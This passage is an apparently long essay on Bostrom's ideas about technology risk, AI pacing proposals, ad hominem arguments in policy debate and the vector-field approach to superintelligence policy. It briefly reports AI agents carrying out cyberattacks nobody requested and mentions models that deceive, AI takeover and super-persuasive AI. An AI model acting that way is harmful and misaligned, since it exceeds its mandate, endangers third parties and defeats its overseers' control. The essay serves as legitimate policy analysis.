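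Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states can't reliably prevent individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. In the worked example, a black ball without a defence means the gap never closes, so an annual risk of 2 per cent adds up to about a 64 per cent chance of catastrophe over fifty years. That is why Bostrom considers much stronger preventive policing and global governance, which many readers find about as alarming as the original danger.

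Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues (2022) developed a more practical version in *Differential Technology Development*. Bostrom directly influenced this work, and co-author Anders Sandberg was his colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute. *Differential Technology Development* divides risk-reducing technologies into three kinds. A safety technology makes a risky technology less dangerous, as an electronic lock does for a nuclear weapon. A defensive technology protects people without changing the risky technology, as a vaccine does. A substitute does the same job with less risk, as solar panels can in place of a coal plant. Sandbrink and colleagues also argue that the approach can help even when a harmful technology is already widespread, as with low-emission energy. This partly answers the worry about forecasting, because by then people know much more about the harm.

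Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, in 2023 and expanded on it in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). He says that the "d" can also stand for decentralisation, democracy and "differential", so he probably had the older principle in mind. But he distrusts concentrated power far more than Bostrom does, and he mostly prefers building defences to letting an authority decide what to slow down. Even so, in 2025 he suggested that governments might need the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment.

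### Pacing AI

In the summer of 2026, over a thousand employees of leading AI developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed in a given jurisdiction.

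Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that developers must slow improvements in capability so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". This closely resembles differential technological development, but he presents it as a response to recent events, and his case doesn't depend on Bostrom's argument. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

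Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models were too weak to deceive or act coherently in the world, and studying them to make later models safe would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. A pause then would have resembled the fourth row of the table, with danger and defence both arriving later. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn a good deal about what goes wrong by studying current models.

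In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first. But he rejects the view that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, since the risk depends on how developers train, test and safeguard their systems. Lifland and colleagues also address the worry about rivals, arguing that Chinese companies learn from American models and may steal American methods, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. If so, a slowdown would shrink the American lead less than it seems, though it would not slow the progress Chinese companies make by themselves.

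Pacing also requires a way to measure progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes measuring how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a very large body of data. The usual measure is the loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale, and lower values of either mean better predictions. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

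This is stricter than a delay of a fixed length. In the worked example, it would require holding back the dangerous technology until the defence was ready. That would reduce the gap to zero if everyone complied and the milestone really marked a working defence. It is very close to what Bostrom wanted for nanotechnology.

The measure can misrank models that split text differently. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) explains that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their average loss per piece. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 300. If one divides it into 100 pieces and the other into 150, their average losses are 3 and 2, and the second model wrongly looks more advanced.

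Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December by publishing his company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so a company could stay under the limit while making its models considerably more capable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) worry that developers could also game the measure, since a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly. They think perplexity limits would do some good, but less than other ways of pacing.

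One alternative is to limit how companies use their computing power. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies disclose this use, let an auditor check the figures, and then move some computing power from capabilities research to safety research and serving customers. In their illustration, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of the total, while other research rises from 4 to 11 per cent. Of the pacing proposals, this is perhaps the closest to Bostrom's principle, because it slows dangerous work and speeds up protective work at the same time. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year, but they doubt that this would be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

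Their plan needs a rule for telling capabilities research from everything else, so Nielsen's objection applies here too. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect definition. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than leave dangerous work outside the limit. This seems sensible, though it may slow some work on defences.

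Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. That is a good reason to want outside regulators, but it is not much evidence about whether AI is advancing too fast.

In recent work, Bostrom favours shorter delays than one might expect. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, he calculates that developing superintelligence could lengthen people's expected lives even if it carried a 97 per cent chance of extinction. This is because everyone now alive will otherwise die within decades, whereas superintelligence might extend life radically. Suppose someone expects to live 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 if it goes well. Her life expectancy is the same either way if the chance of success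 is 40 divided by 1,400, or just under 3 per cent.

That calculation compares building superintelligence with never building it. When Bostrom considers when to launch it, he usually finds that a delay of months or a few years is best. Longer delays make sense only if safety research is moving at a moderate pace. If it is very fast, the risk will soon be low anyway, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little. He calls his strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards the capability but be ready to slow down near deployment, when researchers have the actual system to study. Amodei also thinks time is most valuable late in the process. But Bostrom's figures measure the life expectancy of people now alive, whereas in 2002 he counted all future generations among those with a stake in avoiding extinction. Including them would justify a much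 longer wait for a small reduction in risk.

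## Which considerations a policy debate should admit

Participants in a policy debate can settle much of it in advance by agreeing on what to consider, such as whether future generations count. Bostrom devotes more than two fifths of the 2007 essay to this subject, in the sections "Limiting the scope of our deliberations?" and "Expanding the scope of our deliberations?"

### The rule against personal arguments

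A policy debate should perhaps not admit every relevant consideration. To show why, Bostrom discusses ad hominem arguments, which attack a claim by pointing to facts about the person who makes it. Scientists have a convention against them, usually justified on the grounds that the truth of a claim does not depend on who makes it. Bostrom thinks this is plainly correct as a narrow point of logic.

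But Bostrom points out that no scientist decides what to believe only by examining the primary evidence. Scientists also trust what they read in textbooks and journals and what colleagues tell them around the coffee machine, and scientific knowledge could not accumulate otherwise. They therefore have to judge how reliable people are, and it helps to know who paid for the work, what the author's peers think of her, what would advance her career, and whether she is honest, able or ideologically biased.

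A post on an Oxford ethics blog, *Could ad hominem arguments sometimes be OK?*, contrasts two cases. If a philosopher makes an argument about abortion, it is useless to reply that she cheats on her taxes. But if a psychologist who used to belong to the Ku Klux Klan argues that black people are less intelligent than white people, his past is a reason to be more cautious about his results, though it can't disprove them. The cases probably differ because readers can check the philosopher's whole argument themselves, but have to trust the psychologist about how he collected and interpreted his data.

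An example with invented numbers shows how much such facts can matter. Suppose a regulator thinks a new nanomaterial has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, and then reads a study that concludes it is safe. Independent researchers reach that conclusion 90 per cent of the time when a material is safe and 20 per cent of the time when it isn't. For researchers paid by the manufacturer, the figures are 95 and 70 per cent. By Bayes' theorem, an independent study should raise her confidence to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.20), or about 82 per cent, and a company study to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70), or about 58 per cent. If she can't find out who paid, and half of all studies come from each group, she should be about 67 per cent confident whichever group produced the study. If she approves any material she is more than 60 per cent confident is safe, she would then approve this one on the basis of a company study,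 which she would not have done had she known who paid for it.

Bostrom suggests that so many people support the convention against ad hominem arguments because experience has shown how easily people abuse them. He writes that such arguments "bring out our inner Neanderthal". Discussions that allow them without restriction tend to turn into personal feuds, and people stop reasoning together.

A group may reason better if its members agree to ignore some relevant information. Ideal reasoners could not expect to do worse by learning a relevant fact without effort, because they would give it exactly the weight it deserved. Anyone who proposes excluding a kind of information therefore has to show that real people would misuse it. Courts make a similar judgement when they keep a defendant's earlier convictions from a jury.

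### Testing an exclusion

One could test whether excluding a consideration, such as researchers' motives, helps a debate by giving groups the same evidence about questions whose answers are already known and letting only some of the groups discuss that consideration. One question might be whether a particular material turned out to be toxic. The exclusion helps if the groups that follow it reach more accurate conclusions. Greater politeness isn't enough, since a polite group can still be wrong.

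The test should also include milder rules. Many scientific journals require authors to declare their funding but expect reviewers to criticise the paper, not the author. Under a similar rule, the regulator would learn who paid for each study without anyone having to make an accusation. Bostrom's argument is a decent case against the unrestricted use of personal arguments, but a much weaker case for withholding the facts behind them.

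Those facts matter in debates about technology. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) reports that Google, Microsoft and other companies fund many of the scholars who write about technology policy and ethics, often without the scholars disclosing it. It also quotes Ochigame, who worked in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab and thought that talk of "ethical AI" served a Silicon Valley effort to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. If a scholar argues that voluntary principles work better than laws, readers should know whether she takes money from a company the laws would restrict. A strict convention against raising the matter would mostly protect people who want to conceal such ties.

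Exclusions can also benefit whoever sets them. *Power and Play* (2024), a study of how teams discuss AI ethics, found that calling an issue "out of scope" is a soft way to dismiss it, because this implies that the team can't act on a concern without denying that the concern is valid. The phrase also makes a subjective judgement about priorities sound objective. Some participants from companies treated experiences and passions from outside work as out of scope. Teams do have to limit their discussions, and the study doesn't show that the dismissed concerns were correct. But there is good reason to be suspicious when the people a change would burden also decide what is in scope.

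Excluding a consideration does the most damage when that consideration is crucial. The group may then reason carefully and amicably towards the wrong conclusion, and it is unlikely to notice because raising the missing point would break the rules. A sensible precaution is to have a separate body, exempt from the rules, review the excluded material from time to time.

### Strategic messages

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers discouraging another practice, which he calls second-guessing. People second-guess when they choose what to say for the reaction they expect, even if it isn't what they think. For example, someone might publicly support a large nanotechnology project only to frighten society into preparing. Haggstrom (2014) discusses Bostrom's passage on second-guessing in *Superintelligence odds and ends III*.

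Bostrom doubts that such schemes work reliably, since other people will ignore a message, misunderstand it or use it for their own purposes. He also thinks that if everybody used them, it would be harder to tell what anyone really believed. He says there "may" be a moral case for refraining. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, is firmer. He often deliberately says things that are not strategically optimal, and thinks it would be a nightmare if nobody in a debate could tell what others really thought. One of his readers replied that debate is surely like that already.

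A rule of candour should not forbid discussing strategy. Several steps of the nanotechnology ladder concern how governments, rivals and researchers will react, as does much of the case for differential technological development. People can discuss those reactions openly and still say what they believe. But the rule is hard to enforce, because listeners usually can't recognise an insincere policy proposal, though they can usually recognise a personal attack.

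### When a technology changes the standard

The case for widening a policy debate starts with the effects that ordinary assessments omit. A regulator can estimate how many people a new material will poison much more easily than how a technology will change culture or human nature. But if the effects on culture or human nature are the largest, leaving them out because they are hard to measure is a serious mistake.

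They also raise a problem that better measurement would not solve. Most people today would hate to lose the privacy of their own minds to an implant that lets people share their thoughts. But twenty years after getting the implant, nearly every user might look back on that privacy as lonely and primitive. They would consider the implant a success, even though it is a disaster by our standards.

If we judge only by present values, each generation can veto any change it finds strange, and we may mistake the familiar for the good. Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a "reversal test" for this bias in 2006. Under the test, someone who thinks that raising a human trait such as intelligence would be bad must say whether lowering it would be good. If they reject both, they should explain why the present level is about right. The test can expose an unreasonable attachment to the way things are, but there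 may be good reasons to prefer the present level, and the test doesn't determine which values to use instead.

Judging by future values is worse in one respect, because an implant that also made its users love it would pass automatically. Bostrom's 2004 paper on human evolution describes how unregulated competition might produce complex and intelligent forms of organisation while gradually eliminating every kind of being worth caring about. The survivors' approval of that outcome would be little reassurance.

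Perhaps we should trust people who have lived both with and without a technology. This works fairly well for printing, since someone who learns to read as an adult can compare the two conditions, but badly for the implant, because using it changes the person who is judging. A society could at least introduce such a device slowly, let users stop, and make sure that people with and without it can argue about it for some years. This would keep people with different values in the debate, though it wouldn't settle whose values count.

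### Institutions that can respond

At the end of *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions*, Bostrom is interested in how institutions gather information and how they make and carry out decisions about matters such as regulation and funding.

A government can deal with a new danger only if it notices the danger, chooses a good response and carries it out. If its chances of success at each successive step are 90, 80 and 50 per cent, it will deal with the danger 36 per cent of the time. Perfect detection would raise this only to 40 per cent, whereas an 80 per cent chance of carrying out the response would raise it to about 58 per cent. People who study technology tend to recommend more study, which may not be what a particular government most needs.

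Bostrom returned to the subject in "Smart Policy" (2011), a short article with Rebecca Roache, which recommends that governments protect and enhance the ability of individuals and institutions to think well. The difficulty about values reappears here, though, because an institution can be very good at finding things out and getting things done and still do something terrible.

### Directions instead of an ideal policy

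A debate about values can go on indefinitely, and governments need policies in the meantime. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, try to give advice that people with very different values could accept. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence will arrive this century, and ask how that prospect should change whatever policy someone already favours.

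They call their method a "vector field" approach. A vector field assigns an arrow to every point in a space. Here the points are political positions, and each arrow shows which way a person with that position should move. Suppose a person now thinks states should put emphasis *X* on economic equality, and let *Y* be the special circumstances that superintelligence would create. That person should then favour an emphasis of *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*), where *f* is some fairly simple function. In the simplest case, *f* adds the same amount to everyone's *X*. If every ideology needed its own separate answer, *f* would just be a lookup table and the method would be useless.

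For example, their policy desideratum of "universal benefit" responds to the special circumstance that building superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who never agreed to it. They describe a little girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. She would share the risk, so fairness requires that she also get a share of the benefits if things go well.

A socialist might already want 30 per cent of the gains from new technology shared with the whole world, while a libertarian wants none of them shared. The principle that people who endanger others without their consent owe them something gives the socialist a further reason to share. The libertarian opposes redistribution but probably accepts this principle. If it adds five percentage points to the share each supports, the socialist moves to 35 per cent and the libertarian to 5 per cent. They still disagree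 about how much to share, but both now favour sharing more than they did.

An appeal to fairness would not persuade someone who doesn't care about it. But Bostrom and colleagues add that nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence or where, so even a selfish person who dislikes risk should want some sharing of the gains as insurance. Sharing might also be cheap, since they calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its size, 5 per cent of output would give everyone $40,000 a year.

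This method sets aside the question of which values are correct, although it is obviously relevant, because people would otherwise argue about nothing else. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader's summary, observes that the 2016 version of the paper barely mentioned the vector field idea, and guesses that Bostrom and his co-authors made it prominent because readers kept trying to turn the paper into a standard argument about values. The paper also admits subjects that most policy debates ignore, such as the mistreatment of digital minds. It suggests that AI researchers may have to consider the strategic effects of their findings, although scientists have traditionally prized curiosity and openness.

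Bostrom and colleagues also exclude advice that would be bad for everyone if everyone followed it. For example, superintelligence might give two countries stronger reasons to attack each other, but nobody would want "put greater emphasis on attacking each other" adopted as a general recommendation. This exclusion is reasonable in a list of shared goals, but it means that a government can't use the list alone to decide what to do about a rival that is preparing to attack.

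Their recommendations about process resemble the précis's list of what institutions do. They want wise, technically informed decision-makers who can act quickly and carry out decisions worldwide, or else they want the technology slowed until ordinary procedures can keep up. They also want "adaptability", the capacity to revise laws and norms that no longer fit.

Consent is one of the paper's examples. We usually think a deal is acceptable if both sides freely agree to it. But if an AI could persuade almost anyone of almost anything, agreement would be very weak evidence that a deal was acceptable, and people might need an AI adviser of their own before their consent counted. Voting could also become a problem if digital minds had the vote and could copy themselves, because a faction could win elections by making more voters. A democracy would then have to deny some persons an equal vote,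 restrict the creation of new persons, or let people effectively buy power.

These examples make the problem of changing values harder. The method starts from the positions people hold now, and superintelligence could alter those positions or replace most of the people who hold them. Bostrom and colleagues want norms to adapt "as appropriate", but a society that has just been exposed to a super-persuader may be unable to judge what is appropriate.

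The method also leaves the problem of prediction unsolved, because the special circumstances are assumptions. If superintelligence turned out to endanger nobody, this argument for universal benefit would fail. Even people who grant the assumptions may disagree about what follows from them. A commenter on the reader's notes objected that the same facts may matter quite differently to someone who cares about material consumption and someone who cares about dignity and relationships.

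The arrows also don't specify how far policy should move in each direction. Bostrom and colleagues want both rapid progress and safety, so a two-year delay for safety research would serve one aim and set back the other. To decide whether to delay, a government would have to judge how much each aim matters, which would reopen the argument about values that the method was designed to avoid. Bostrom and colleagues leave concrete proposals to later research and expect that these would have to differ by actor, since a research funder and a large state can do very different things.
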